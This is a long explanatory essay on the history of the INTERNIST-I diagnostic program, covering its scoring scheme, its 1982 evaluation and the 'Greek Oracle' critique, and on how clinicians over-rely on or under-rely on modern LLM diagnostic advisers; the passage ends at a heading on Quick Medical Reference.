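# Diagnostic AI advisers and the clinician's own reasoning: the INTERNIST-I "Greek Oracle" critique and the evidence since

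## What a diagnostic adviser does and what it leaves to the clinician

A diagnostic adviser is software that proposes, ranks or criticises diagnoses for a clinician who remains responsible for the patient. Researchers have built such programs since the early 1970s, and each time they have had to decide how much of the reasoning to give to the program and how much to leave to the clinician. INTERNIST-I, one of the early programs, did most of the reasoning. Its developers later rejected that approach, which they called the "Greek Oracle" model.

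A 24-year-old woman comes to an emergency department in the evening with a fever and pain in the lower right of her abdomen. When the doctor asks how it began, she says the pain started around her navel that morning and then moved. He considers three explanations: appendicitis, Crohn's disease (a chronic inflammation of the bowel, which her sister has) and a pregnancy outside the womb. A pregnancy test is negative. A scan shows an inflamed appendix, and he calls the surgeon.

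The core of this case comes from *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010), which compares appendicitis with Crohn's disease because the two can produce the same findings in a different order. Miller's appendicitis patient has pain at the navel, then at the lower right some hours later, then fever. His Crohn's patient has had the lower right pain and the fever for a long time, and the pain at the navel comes last. Without the times, the two lists of findings look nearly the same.

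### The steps of diagnosis

In that visit, the doctor noticed and gathered findings, formed hypotheses, chose the next question or test, weighed what he learned, and committed to an answer. These five steps overlap and repeat. *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a US National Academies report on diagnostic error, presents diagnosis as a cycle in which clinicians gather information, interpret it, arrive at a working diagnosis, ask whether they know enough, and repeat the process if they do not. The working diagnosis is often still a list of diseases that could explain the patient's findings, usually ranked by likelihood, which clinicians call the differential diagnosis. Here the list had three entries before the pregnancy test and two after it.

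Doctors start forming hypotheses before they have collected all the findings. In the 1970s, Elstein and other researchers asked doctors and students to think aloud while they dealt with simulated patients. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* recounts that the doctors formed one or a few hypotheses early in the encounter and then looked for information to confirm or refute them. The question about how the pain began fits that pattern, since a doctor asks it when he already suspects the appendix. The students worked the same way, but the experts had better hypotheses. Help with forming hypotheses is therefore valuable, but doctors would lose a lot by giving that step away.

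Errors also occur in choosing the test. According to the National Academies, laboratory analysis causes few errors and the choice of test causes more, and primary care clinicians report being unsure which laboratory test to order in about 15% of diagnostic encounters.

The formal way to weigh the result is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, although the 2026 review *Transforming clinical reasoning* notes that clinicians mostly apply it by feel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the doctor puts the chance of appendicitis at 40% before the scan, and that the scan detects 95% of inflamed appendixes but also gives a false alarm in 5% of patients without one. Of 100 such patients, 40 have appendicitis, and the scan flags 38 of them along with 3 of the other 60. A positive scan therefore means appendicitis in 38 cases out of 41, or about 93%. If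 nobody had asked how the pain began, the doctor might have started from 5%, and the same positive scan would have raised the chance only to 50%. So whoever gathers the findings and frames the hypotheses has determined much of the answer before anyone weighs the result.

A clinician can commit to a diagnosis without being certain of it. The National Academies committee describes the aim as reducing uncertainty enough to make good decisions about care, and it counts the patient's response to treatment as further evidence.

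### Who holds which step

Software can take over any of these steps. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered engineers a way to decide which functions of a system to automate and how far. They distinguished four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out), each of which can range separately from fully manual to fully automatic. The scheme carries over easily to medicine because the National Academies committee drew its cycle of diagnosis from an adaptation of this model.

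In an emergency department, scribe software might record the conversation and draft the note, so it determines which of the patient's words reach the record. The doctor might then paste the note into a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on a vast body of text that can read a case description and answer in prose. The LLM would return a differential diagnosis and recommend a scan. Image software would then label the scan, much as the skin cancer tool described in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* labels a lesion benign or malignant and leaves the doctor to compare the label with the picture. By contrast, *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* (2022) classes IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, as fully automated, the highest level of autonomy.

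An active reasoner is a clinician who forms hypotheses, chooses what to ask or test, and weighs advice against their own judgement. The doctor who suspected the appendix, asked about the navel and only then consulted an LLM would be one. A colleague who pastes in the scribe's note, orders the scan that the LLM recommends, reads the label on the image and calls the surgeon would not. "Active" and "passive" describe who does each step, and a signature reveals very little about that, since both clinicians reach the right diagnosis and sign the chart. European device law has the same difficulty. It uses a product's intended purpose to separate software that informs a clinical decision from software that drives one, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the product's practical influence depends on how people behave when they use it.

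A clinician can also be active at one step and passive at another, sometimes without having thought about it. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 17% of physicians reported using AI for assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024, and 28% reported using it to summarise patients' charts. Summarising a chart is part of the first step, though few people would call it diagnostic advice, because the doctor may never consider a finding that the summary leaves out.

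General practice trainees in Germany, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), said they usually worked out their own diagnostic ideas first and then used an LLM to check or challenge them. One trainee, who used it to find diagnoses that had not yet come to mind, said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." An active reasoner would hope to work this way. But interviews record what people believe about their own habits, and someone whom the software had persuaded might give the same account.

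### Too much trust, too little, and justified trust

In a different version of the evening, the patient mentions in passing that her stomach has been upset for some weeks, and the scribe software writes "right lower abdominal pain and fever, several weeks". The doctor does not read the note back, because the notes are usually right and six other patients are waiting. This is automation complacency, which means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments across many kinds of work, found that complacency arises when other tasks, such as seeing the waiting patients, compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

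Working from the faulty note, the LLM ranks Crohn's disease first and appendicitis a distant third. The doctor reads the list carefully. He remembers what the patient told him about her navel and thinks it points to the appendix, but he defers to the list. This is automation bias, which means giving automated advice more weight than it deserves. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes Mosier and colleagues' definition of it as using automated cues in place of vigilant information seeking. Mosier and colleagues divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. Following wrong advice is a commission error, as when the doctor books a bowel clinic appointment for a woman who needs an operation. Missing something because the system did not flag it is an omission error. If the LLM's list of next steps leaves out a pregnancy test, and a doctor who would otherwise have ordered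 one sends her to the scanner without it, he has made an omission error. Nobody notices this error because she is not pregnant and comes to no harm from it.

Complacency and bias are hard to tell apart from the outside, since the patient may go home with the wrong diagnosis either way. The 2010 review proposed a single model, based on attention, to explain both. The difference still matters to anyone designing an adviser, because a doctor who never looked at the note needs a reason to look, while one who looked and still yielded to the advice needs stronger grounds for questioning it.

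Over-reliance and under-reliance describe what the doctor did with the advice, whatever the doctor was thinking. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, as the doctor did with Crohn's disease. Parasuraman and Riley called this "misuse" of automation in 1997. Under-reliance is rejecting right advice. If the scribe had recorded the pain correctly, the LLM would presumably have put appendicitis first, and a doctor fixed on the sister's Crohn's disease might have rejected it. A remedy for one can make the other worse, because a warning that makes doctors more suspicious of bad advice may also make them more suspicious of good advice.

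None of these terms fits a doctor who follows a reliable adviser for good reason. An LLM might be right in 90 of every 100 patients like this one, while a doctor working alone is right in 75. If nothing about the patient or the output marks out the LLM's ten failures, a doctor who always follows it will over-rely ten times but still do better than by deciding alone, so the trust is justified. A count of wrong advice accepted therefore cannot establish bias by itself. There must also be evidence that the doctor gave the advice more weight than its record supported, or passed over a sign that should have raised a doubt. The patient's own account of where the pain began was such a sign.

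### From hand-built programs to language models

The first advisers contained only what people had entered by hand. At the University of Leeds, a program for acute abdominal pain, this patient's complaint, went into service in 1971. Work on INTERNIST-I began in Pittsburgh the same year. According to Miller, a contributor typically needed two to four weeks of full-time reading to describe one disease for it. Programs with hand-written rules struggled with the breadth of ordinary diagnosis. By 2019, when *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* surveyed the field, most research had moved to software that learns from labelled examples, often for one narrow task such as spotting cancer in photographs of skin. LLMs can again be used for a broad range of cases, because a doctor can describe any patient to them in ordinary words. The Miami Herald reported in 2026 on a crowded market that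 included OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinicians' questions from medical literature, the long-established reference work UpToDate, and OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians. OpenEvidence had 703,265 monthly users among American physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants by June 2026, up from 355 in January 2024, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*.

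Clinicians sent OpenEvidence some 270 million questions over the two and a half years, and 13.9% of them, nearly 38 million, concerned diagnosis. Three of the study's authors work for the company. The study measured use, so it cannot show whether the answers were right or whether patients did better, a limit that Nonalgorithmic's blog post *When the answer will be there* (2026) stresses. The post also notes that between 35% and 88% of the questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the clinician's own field. This bears on over-reliance, because doctors presumably have the least knowledge to weigh an answer against when the question is outside their field.

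Hospitals do not always choose these tools. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes doctors going around their IT departments to use them. A hospital could set up its own record system so that doctors write down their diagnosis before seeing the software's, but it would struggle to enforce that step when a doctor uses an app on a phone.

Two questions remain, and answering one does not answer the other. The first is whether design (the order of the work, the form of the advice and the evidence on the screen) can keep a clinician's judgement independent of the adviser's. The second is whether independent judgement improves care. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis* (2026) reports that LLMs have solved complex simulated cases at least as often as expert clinicians, but that few studies have tested them in real clinical care. The difference between simulated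 and real cases may matter a good deal, because written cases, like the brief examination scenarios in *Assessing the validity of test scores using response process data*, come with the findings already gathered. Protecting the doctor's judgement could harm patients if the LLM is right more often at every step, but it may get a patient to surgery in time if only the doctor heard her say that the pain had moved.

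## How an INTERNIST-I consultation worked

The physician supplied a patient's findings, and INTERNIST-I ranked the diseases that could explain them. The program then chose which further findings to ask for, weighed the physician's answers and reported its diagnoses one at a time. The physician had no other part in the diagnostic work.

Jack Myers, chairman of medicine at the University of Pittsburgh until 1970, began the project to address two problems he recalls in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*. Internal medicine had grown too large for any one person to know, and busy doctors often failed to think of an unusual disease even when they had the facts that pointed to it. Neither Myers nor Harry Pople, the computer scientist who joined him, knew anything about the other's field. So Myers worked through dozens of published cases, explaining at each step what the findings meant to him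 and why he was considering certain diagnoses, and Pople wrote programs to imitate him.

Pople was modelling a consultant who took a case from the first findings to the final diagnosis, and INTERNIST-I did the same. A program that only reminded doctors of unusual diseases might have met much of the need that Myers saw.

Myers and Pople's first attempt included a lot of anatomy and physiology, which made it slow and liable to get stuck in loops. According to Miller, who joined in 1973 as a medical student, its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings. Myers and Pople therefore gave up most of the reasoning about causes and had the program match findings to diseases directly. They first demonstrated this version in 1974, according to Pople's *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems* (1982).

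### Disease profiles and their numbers

*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) gives the fullest account of the finished program. By then the knowledge base held over 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings, and had taken 15 person-years of work. The developers estimated that it covered 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. About 2,600 links recorded which diseases cause, precede or predispose to others. About 6,500 entries recorded how one finding bears on another, for example that a patient with infrequent periods must be female.

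Each disease had a profile listing the findings that doctors had reported in patients with it. Each finding had two numbers. Its evoking strength, from 0 to 5, expressed how strongly a doctor who saw the finding should suspect the disease. Its frequency, from 1 to 5, estimated how often patients with the disease had the finding. A finding could score high on one and low on the other. Most people with alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by drinking, lose their appetite, so anorexia had a frequency of 4 in that profile. Its evoking strength was 0 because loss of appetite occurs in so many illnesses.

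A third number, import, was assigned to each finding regardless of the disease. It rated how important it was to explain the finding, on a scale from 1 to 5. Myers gives anorexia as an example of import 1 and a massively enlarged spleen as one of import 5.

Evoking strength resembles the probability of the disease given the finding, and frequency resembles the probability of the finding given the disease. INTERNIST-I did not apply Bayes' rule to these numbers, but converted them into points and added them up. Miller and colleagues describe the numbers as shorthand for judgement, because the medical literature seldom contained true quantities. *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base* (1991) calls the scheme "quasi-probabilistic". In *Towards a Better Understanding of the INTERNIST-1 Knowledge Base*, Heckerman and Miller considered one probabilistic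 interpretation of evoking strength based on its definition and another based on how the scoring used it.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987) group INTERNIST with programs that match a patient to stored profiles. They distinguish these programs from the flow charts of the 1960s and from systems that chain together if-then rules.

### Entering and scoring a case

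The user sat at a terminal connected to SUMEX-AIM, a Stanford computer where only researchers with federal grant support could get an account. The user typed the findings that were present, then those that were absent. Physicians chose which findings to report, but they had to use the program's exact wording, such as ABDOMEN PAIN RIGHT UPPER QUADRANT.

The vocabulary could record almost nothing about when things happened, so Miller's appendicitis and Crohn's patients would have differed only in whether the user entered the abdominal pain as acute or chronic. Physicians also could not express doubt about a finding, which was either present, absent or not available, so a test result they distrusted counted as much as one they were sure of.

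The program retrieved every disease whose profile included at least one of the patient's findings and gave each disease a score. A disease gained points for each finding it explained, according to evoking strength. It lost points for each finding on its profile that the patient was known not to have, according to frequency. It also lost points for each finding the patient had that was not on its profile, according to import.

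| Number in the knowledge base | Evoking strength: finding present and explained | Frequency: finding expected but absent | Import: finding present but unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

Pople explains that the points rise steeply because the developers wanted two findings with an evoking strength of 4 to count as much as one with a strength of 5, and so on down the scale.

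Suppose a patient has jaundice, a moderately enlarged liver, and an SGOT level between 120 and 400. SGOT is an enzyme that damaged liver cells release into the blood. A biopsy shows Mallory bodies, which are clumps of abnormal protein in the liver cells. The patient is eating normally and has one other finding, of import 3, that is not on the profile of alcoholic hepatitis. INTERNIST-I then scores alcoholic hepatitis as follows.

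- Jaundice adds 4. Its evoking strength is 1, because alcoholic hepatitis is a rare or unusual cause of jaundice.
- The moderately enlarged liver adds another 4 for the same reason.
- The SGOT level adds 10. Its evoking strength is 2, which means that alcoholic hepatitis accounts for a substantial minority of such results.
- Mallory bodies add 20. Their evoking strength is 3, which means that alcoholic hepatitis is their most common cause but not the overwhelming one.
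- The normal appetite takes away 15, because anorexia has a frequency of 4 and the program expects it in a substantial majority of cases.
- The unexplained finding takes away 10, the penalty for import 3.

The net score is 4 + 4 + 10 + 20 − 15 − 10 = 13.

The good appetite cancelled most of the points from the biopsy. If the patient had lost their appetite, the score would have been 29, because the program would have removed the 15-point penalty and added 1 point for a finding with an evoking strength of 0. If the unexplained finding had been a massively enlarged spleen, the penalty would have been 40 instead of 10 and the score would have been −17. A doctor might well think that a good appetite should not count so heavily against a biopsy, but the physician at the terminal had no part in the scoring and could not adjust a weight for a particular patient.

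The scores also depended on complete profiles. If a contributor mistakenly left a finding off a disease's profile, the program treated that finding as something the disease could not explain. Myers says such omissions could be particularly troublesome.

### Competitors, questions and conclusions

The ranked list mixed rival explanations of the same findings with diseases that the patient might have at the same time. To separate them, the program identified the competitors of the highest-scoring disease. Two diseases were competitors if one explained every finding that the other explained. Otherwise, the patient might have both.

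For example, suppose a patient has jaundice, an enlarged liver and a cough. A liver disease that explains the jaundice and the enlarged liver competes with a disease that explains only the jaundice, because adding the second disease would not explain any more of the findings. The liver disease does not compete with a lung disease that explains only the cough, because both are needed to explain all three findings.

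Miller and colleagues call this rule "remarkably powerful yet simple", and it let the program handle patients who had several diseases. They had first hoped to group diseases by category, but their hierarchy gave each disease only one place, and infectious mononucleosis belongs with both liver and lymph node infections. Oddly, though, the program stops treating two very similar liver diseases as competitors as soon as each explains a finding that the other does not, even if those findings are trivial. The developers acknowledge that the resulting groups did not always resemble those a clinician would make.

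If the leading disease had no competitors, the program accepted it as a diagnosis immediately. Otherwise, the program accepted it once it led the nearest competitor by at least 90 points. The developers chose 90 because it is slightly more than the 80 points given for a pathognomonic finding, one that establishes the disease by itself. Absolute scores didn't matter, so the program would have accepted alcoholic hepatitis with its 13 points if the nearest competitor had −77, but would not yet have accepted a disease with 200 points if a competitor had 150.

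A relative rule allows diagnosis by elimination, which is useful when the decisive evidence would require a biopsy or an autopsy. Pople cites some support from Sherman's master's thesis at MIT, which compared two algorithms on 35 cases of birth defects. The one modelled on INTERNIST-I reached the correct diagnosis in 34 cases and no diagnosis in the other. The one that required a fixed score reached the correct diagnosis in 30. The differences in their failures were not statistically significant, and Sherman used neither INTERNIST-I's code nor its knowledge base. Elimination works only if the right disease is among the candidates. Pople acknowledges that INTERNIST-I could not check whether its set of candidates was the right one, so it could conclude a wrong disease because the other candidates scored lower.

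When no disease was far enough ahead, the program asked questions, and the gaps between the scores determined its strategy:

- With five or more diagnoses within 45 points of the leader, it tried to rule some out. It asked about findings that are common in those diseases, so that a "no" would lower their scores.
- With two to four diagnoses within 45 points, it tried to discriminate between them by asking whatever would drive their scores furthest apart.
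- With the nearest competitor 46 to 89 points behind, it pursued the leader, asking about the findings most specific to that disease.

INTERNIST-I's questions covered the patient's history first, then the physical examination, and then laboratory tests, with the costly or dangerous ones last. The physician answered yes, no or not available. Some prompts covered a whole category of findings, such as the results of a skin examination. In response to these, the physician could enter any finding, including one from another category.

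The physician could not name a suspected disease and have the program assess it. Pople proposed adding this, along with a critique of the physician's interpretation, after hearing from doctors who had used INTERNIST-I on real cases. He wrote that physicians needed to understand where the program's questions came from and to be reassured that it had considered reasonable alternatives, above all their own. The program displayed the findings it was trying to explain, the findings it was disregarding and the diseases it was comparing, but it did not explain its reasoning. Schwartz and colleagues regarded the inability to explain conclusions as a serious weakness of all profile-matching programs. Myers says that students often asked why the program had asked a particular question, and that they had to get the answer from an instructor or look it up in the knowledge base.

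If the program ran out of useful questions while pursuing a leading diagnosis, it relaxed its standard and concluded that diagnosis anyway. If it ran out earlier, it deferred the decision and printed the candidates in order of score, along with a statement that it could not choose between them. The physician then had an unresolved differential diagnosis to weigh.

After each conclusion, the program set aside all the findings the new diagnosis could explain and started again on the rest. It also gave a bonus to diseases linked to the one it had just concluded. For instance, the profile of alcoholic hepatitis lists hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver failure, as a complication with a frequency of 2. The bonus was 20 points times the frequency, so concluding alcoholic hepatitis would have given hepatic encephalopathy 40 points, as much as a finding with an evoking strength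 of 4. The program stopped when every remaining finding had an import of 2 or less.

The program could not withdraw a diagnosis once it had reached one, even if later answers contradicted it. The physician could disbelieve the diagnosis, but the program would still treat the findings credited to it as explained and would keep favouring diseases linked to it.

### Two published consultations

Miller and colleagues printed the transcript of a consultation from May 1981. The patient was a woman over 55 whose case, number 30-1969, had appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The user typed in 50 findings that were present, including jaundice, an enlarged liver, fluid in the abdomen and sharp chest pain. The user also entered 15 that were absent, including chronic alcoholism and fever.

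The program's leading hypothesis was chronic active hepatitis, a persistent inflammation of the liver, and its only close competitor was primary biliary cirrhosis, which destroys the small bile ducts. It asked questions to distinguish between the two. One was whether the patient's cholesterol was low, which would have favoured hepatitis, but the published case did not mention cholesterol. It also asked about fatty deposits in the skin, abnormal red blood cells, the blood urea level and a pigment in the urine. The user answered "no" four times and "not available" twice, and the program then concluded that the patient had chronic active hepatitis. The developers thought it had probably been close to that conclusion before it asked anything.

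Next it concluded that the abdominal fluid was a type that liver disease can cause, and it began to consider hepatic encephalopathy, which had received a bonus because of the hepatitis. It asked whether anyone had sampled the spinal fluid. Nobody had, and no useful questions remained, so it relaxed its standard and concluded that the patient had hepatic encephalopathy as well. The developers stopped the run there because it had covered the relevant major diagnoses. Otherwise the program would have gone on to the arthritis and the pleurisy.

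After typing the initial 65 findings, the user gave seven short answers, none of them "yes". Most of the physician's influence on the result came from the initial list. Someone had to read the case, decide which facts mattered and translate them into the program's vocabulary, which took skill even though it counted as data entry in the program.

Pople published a second consultation, with commentary, as *Internist-I transcript* (1982). The patient was a man with fever, jaundice, muscle pain and failing kidneys who had been exposed to rabbits or other small mammals. The hospital's doctors had correctly diagnosed leptospirosis, an infection that people catch from animals. Pople thought that most experienced physicians would have considered it from the outset because of the animal exposure.

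INTERNIST-I began by setting aside the patient's exposure to animals, because none of the five liver diseases at the top of its list explained it. It asked six questions about the jaundice, the patient's weight and abdominal pain, and the answer to each was no. These answers lowered the liver diseases' scores enough for leptospirosis to reach the top. A "yes" to shaking chills put leptospirosis well ahead of its competitor, and after a positive blood test for the infection, the program concluded that the patient had it. It still asked for two more test results it no longer needed, because it rescored the diseases only after each batch of questions. Later it asked at least 20 questions about the kidneys and had reached no conclusion when the user interrupted it.

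The program got the main diagnosis right, and according to Pople its false starts rarely led to a false conclusion. The false starts did make consultations long. Miller says a case typically took 60 to 90 minutes of a clinician's time, including translating the findings, typing them in and watching the program work. A doctor who suspected leptospirosis at the start could have steered the program by volunteering the blood test result at one of the general prompts, but could not have told it what the result was for.

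### The 1982 evaluation

Miller and colleagues tested the program on clinicopathological conferences, published exercises in which an expert discusses a difficult case before a pathologist reveals the diagnosis. They chose cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969, a year they had not used in developing the program. They reviewed 42 cases and kept the 19 in which every major diagnosis was in the program's knowledge base. These 19 contained 43 major diagnoses.

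The developers compared the program with the clinicians at the Massachusetts General Hospital, where the patients were treated, and with the experts who discussed the cases. A diagnosis was definitive if the program or the doctors stated it outright. A tentative diagnosis counted as correct if the right disease came first on an unresolved list.

| | INTERNIST-I | Hospital clinicians | Expert discussants |
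|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, definitive | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| **Total major diagnoses** | **43** | **43** | **43** |
| Incorrect diagnoses, definitive | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Incorrect diagnoses, tentative | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The program found 25 of the 43 diagnoses, against 28 for the clinicians and 35 for the discussants. The discussants are the closer comparison, because the program received only findings that had been available to them. With so few cases, the gap of three diagnoses between the program and the clinicians means little, but the gap of ten between the program and the discussants is less likely to be due to chance. When the program made a definitive diagnosis, it was right about as often as the clinicians and discussants were. It was right 17 times out of 22 (77%), the clinicians 23 out of 31 (74%), and the discussants 29 out of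 40 (73%). The discussants found more diseases partly because they made more definitive diagnoses.

The selection of cases favored the program. The developers left out 23 of the 42 published cases because the diseases were missing from the knowledge base and the program could never have diagnosed them. They considered such cases an unfair test, which is reasonable for measuring the program's reasoning. But a physician with an undiagnosed patient cannot tell in advance whether the disease is in the knowledge base. Members of the project had also read the final diagnoses before anyone entered the cases, so hindsight could have influenced which findings were entered, although the developers did not alter the knowledge base during the trial.

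One scoring rule was hard on the program, because the developers counted the right disease as a miss if it came second on a tentative list. That is reasonable for a program meant to announce the answer, but a physician still working on the case could get a good deal of help from seeing the right disease in second place. The program might also have helped with diagnoses that physicians missed, since it was correct in seven situations where the clinicians or the discussant had failed to make the diagnosis. The study did not test whether physicians would have recognised those diagnoses as correct, or whether they would have done better with the program than without it.

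Attributing a finding to the wrong disease was the most common cause of error, with six instances. In case 17-1969, the program diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy and attributed the patient's low blood potassium to it. Low potassium can help to bring on hepatic encephalopathy, so the program should have looked for a separate cause. But its disease profiles listed predisposing factors together with effects, and once the program had marked the low potassium as explained, it stopped using that finding to suggest other diseases.

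Two failures came from not recognising how severe something was. In another case, 23-1969, a mass was pressing on the patient's stomach, and the program could not determine whether it came from the liver or the pancreas. It diagnosed liver cancer, but the patient had pancreatitis.

Miller and colleagues also found that the program counted related findings twice. People with a high level of conjugated bilirubin, a bile pigment, in the blood usually have it in the urine too. In the profile of alcoholic hepatitis, each finding had an evoking strength of 2, so a single abnormality added 20 points, as many as Mallory bodies on a biopsy. The double counting favoured the most common explanation for a set of findings, a drawback in a program that Myers had begun partly because doctors overlooked unusual diseases.

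Because the program took on one group of competing diagnoses at a time, in complicated cases it could not look for a single illness that might connect the liver problems, the kidney problems and the fever, as an experienced doctor would have done for the man with leptospirosis. Pople set out to fix this with a successor, CADUCEUS, which would reason about causes. Miller and Myers later used the existing knowledge base differently, in Quick Medical Reference.

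The developers judged INTERNIST-I too unreliable for clinical use and kept it as a research tool. They wanted it to be able to show how it reached its conclusions. They also wrote that a prospective trial would have to compare it with clinicians on accuracy, cost-effectiveness and danger to the patient once they had refined it.

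## The "Greek Oracle" critique and the program that replaced INTERNIST-I

After the 1982 evaluation, Miller at first attributed INTERNIST-I's faults to its reasoning. In *INTERNIST-1/CADUCEUS* (1984), he listed the program's weaknesses in handling anatomy, time, severity and causes. He thought its successor, CADUCEUS, would not be generally available to doctors for another five to ten years. The summary's only reference to the physician's role was the need for "an efficient human interface".

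CADUCEUS stalled because it needed to know how each illness unfolds and how severe each finding can be, and published case series seldom recorded either. According to Miller's 2010 history, Myers remarked that he had already worked on the old knowledge base for ten years and did not have another person-century left. So he and Miller kept the knowledge base as it was and, in 1984 and 1985, began a different program that used it, called Quick Medical Reference (QMR). *The INTERNIST-1/QUICK MEDICAL REFERENCE Project* (Miller, McNeil and colleagues, 1986) describes both programs as sources of "diagnostic assistance" drawing on the same 570 disease profiles.

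Miller and Fred Masarie, a physician who had left surgical training to work on QMR, named the old approach a few years later in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990). They thought that early developers, themselves included, had expected doctors to use a computer much as visitors used an oracle, by bringing a question and waiting for a pronouncement. They believed this over-ambitious model had contributed to the poor acceptance of diagnostic programs. The two-page editorial records a change of mind, and it is testimony from experienced developers, not the result of a study. The change also had practical causes, since CADUCEUS had become too expensive to build and doctors were starting to have computers on their desks.

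In the critique's best-known phrase, Miller says that INTERNIST-I made the physician a "passive observer". The phrase appears in his chapter of Berner's textbook *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2016), where he describes a physician who hands over the history, examination and test results and then only answers the program's questions. Parts of the chapter repeat a review Miller published in 1994, so the phrase may be older than the book, but it is unclear where he first used it. The phrase is also slightly unfair to the physician, whose choice of initial findings strongly influenced the result.

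### What was wrong with an oracle

The simplest complaint was that a consultation with INTERNIST-I took 60 to 90 minutes, longer than a doctor with a full clinic could spend on one patient.

INTERNIST-I also tried to explain every one of a patient's findings, which Miller's chapter calls the "global" diagnostic problem. Doctors rarely have this problem, because most get part of the way through a case before they run into difficulty and can usually finish unaided once they are past it. For example, a doctor in the emergency department who has narrowed the possibilities to appendicitis and Crohn's disease may only want to know which finding best separates the two. In the lecture *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support*, Miller (2002) proposed that a program should act as a "catalyst" for whichever step was holding the user up.

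A study by Osheroff, Miller and colleagues offers some support for this. They watched doctors at an academic hospital and sorted the information the doctors needed into what they already knew, what they knew they lacked, and what was important to the case without their realising it. Two doctors with the same patient can therefore be stuck at different places, and a program that runs the same work-up for both will waste the time of at least one. But the unrecognised needs are awkward for Miller's argument, because a doctor who has not noticed a problem will not ask a program for help with it. INTERNIST-I, though plodding, might have flagged it anyway.

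The third complaint was that the model wasted physicians' special skill as observers. Shortliffe, in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* (1991), agreed with Miller and Masarie that programs of this type had failed to use that skill. His agreement carries some weight because he had built MYCIN, one of the best-known early programs, which identified the bacteria behind serious infections and recommended antibiotics. MYCIN performed as well as experts on challenging cases, but nobody put it into routine use.

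Miller made the fullest case for the physician as observer in a 1990 essay, *Why the Standard View Is Standard*, which argued that people, not machines, understand patients' problems. The *Journal of Medicine and Philosophy* printed it directly after James Mazoue's "Diagnosis Without Doctors". The essay describes diagnosis as partly a matter of "eliciting a portion of the patient's life story", in a passage that Miller quoted again twenty years later. The doctor finds out what the patient's life was like before the illness, how the illness has changed it, and what the patient makes of it. Very little of this could have been recorded in INTERNIST-I's vocabulary of findings.

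The argument is more about information than intelligence. A program could reason perfectly and still have less information about the patient than the clinician who examined her, because no one can type in everything they have noticed. Miller's chapter concludes that the examining clinician must remain the definitive source of information throughout a consultation. That conclusion assumes that the program gets its information about the patient through a clinician. It would be weaker for software that questioned the patient directly or read the whole record, and weaker still if the doctor was hurried and had noticed little.

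Lastly, the physician had no control over what the program asked, in what order, or when the case was closed. Miller thought the user should make all of these decisions, and in 2002 he called the clinician the system's "pilot". His reason follows from the complaint about the global problem. He held that a diagnostic problem begins in the mind of the clinician caring for the patient. In his view, findings copied from a chart become a problem only when someone wants to know something about them, and only that person can say whether the answer has resolved it.

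### From advice that nobody used to advice that people follow too readily

Miller and Masarie were trying to explain why so few doctors used diagnostic programs. The worry now is nearly the opposite, that doctors will eagerly adopt AI advisers and accept too much of what they read. An argument about the first problem does not necessarily apply to the second, and the four complaints differ considerably in how well they apply.

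The complaint about time no longer applies, since an LLM can produce a differential diagnosis from a pasted note in less time than it took to enter a few findings into INTERNIST-I. This speed may have made over-reliance more likely, because INTERNIST-I was too slow for anyone to get into the habit of consulting it about every patient.

Miller's picture of a doctor stuck at one step still describes much actual use. The German trainees in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* turned to LLMs mostly when a case was ambiguous and they wanted more hypotheses. But a tool that takes no effort to use is also available to a doctor who is not stuck and might have reached the answer alone.

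Someone using an LLM has almost all the freedom that Miller wanted. They can ask about one finding, propose a diagnosis, change the subject or stop. But they can also paste in the whole case, ask what is wrong with the patient and copy down the reply, which is as passive as INTERNIST-I forced its users to be. Control over the conversation may be necessary for clinicians to reason actively, but it cannot be enough.

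The complaint about wasted observation still applies almost in full. When the scribe software in the emergency department misrecorded how long the patient had been in pain, the doctor knew the correct duration, which the LLM had not been given. An adviser's fluency cannot supply a missing fact, and may make the gap harder to notice.

Miller worried about misplaced trust as well as neglect. His chapter discusses the Leeds program for acute abdominal pain, which performed very well in the surgical setting it was built for. It could choose from only a few diagnoses, nearly all of them conditions that might need an operation, and it labelled everything else "nonspecific abdominal pain". A patient with lead poisoning or acute intermittent porphyria, an inherited disorder that can cause severe abdominal pain, would have received that reassuring label. Some of the conditions it would have mislabelled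 are both dangerous and treatable. Miller recommended that users understand a program's assumptions and add their own knowledge to its suggestions. That is sensible advice, but it is hardest to follow for the users who know least about the program.

### Quick Medical Reference

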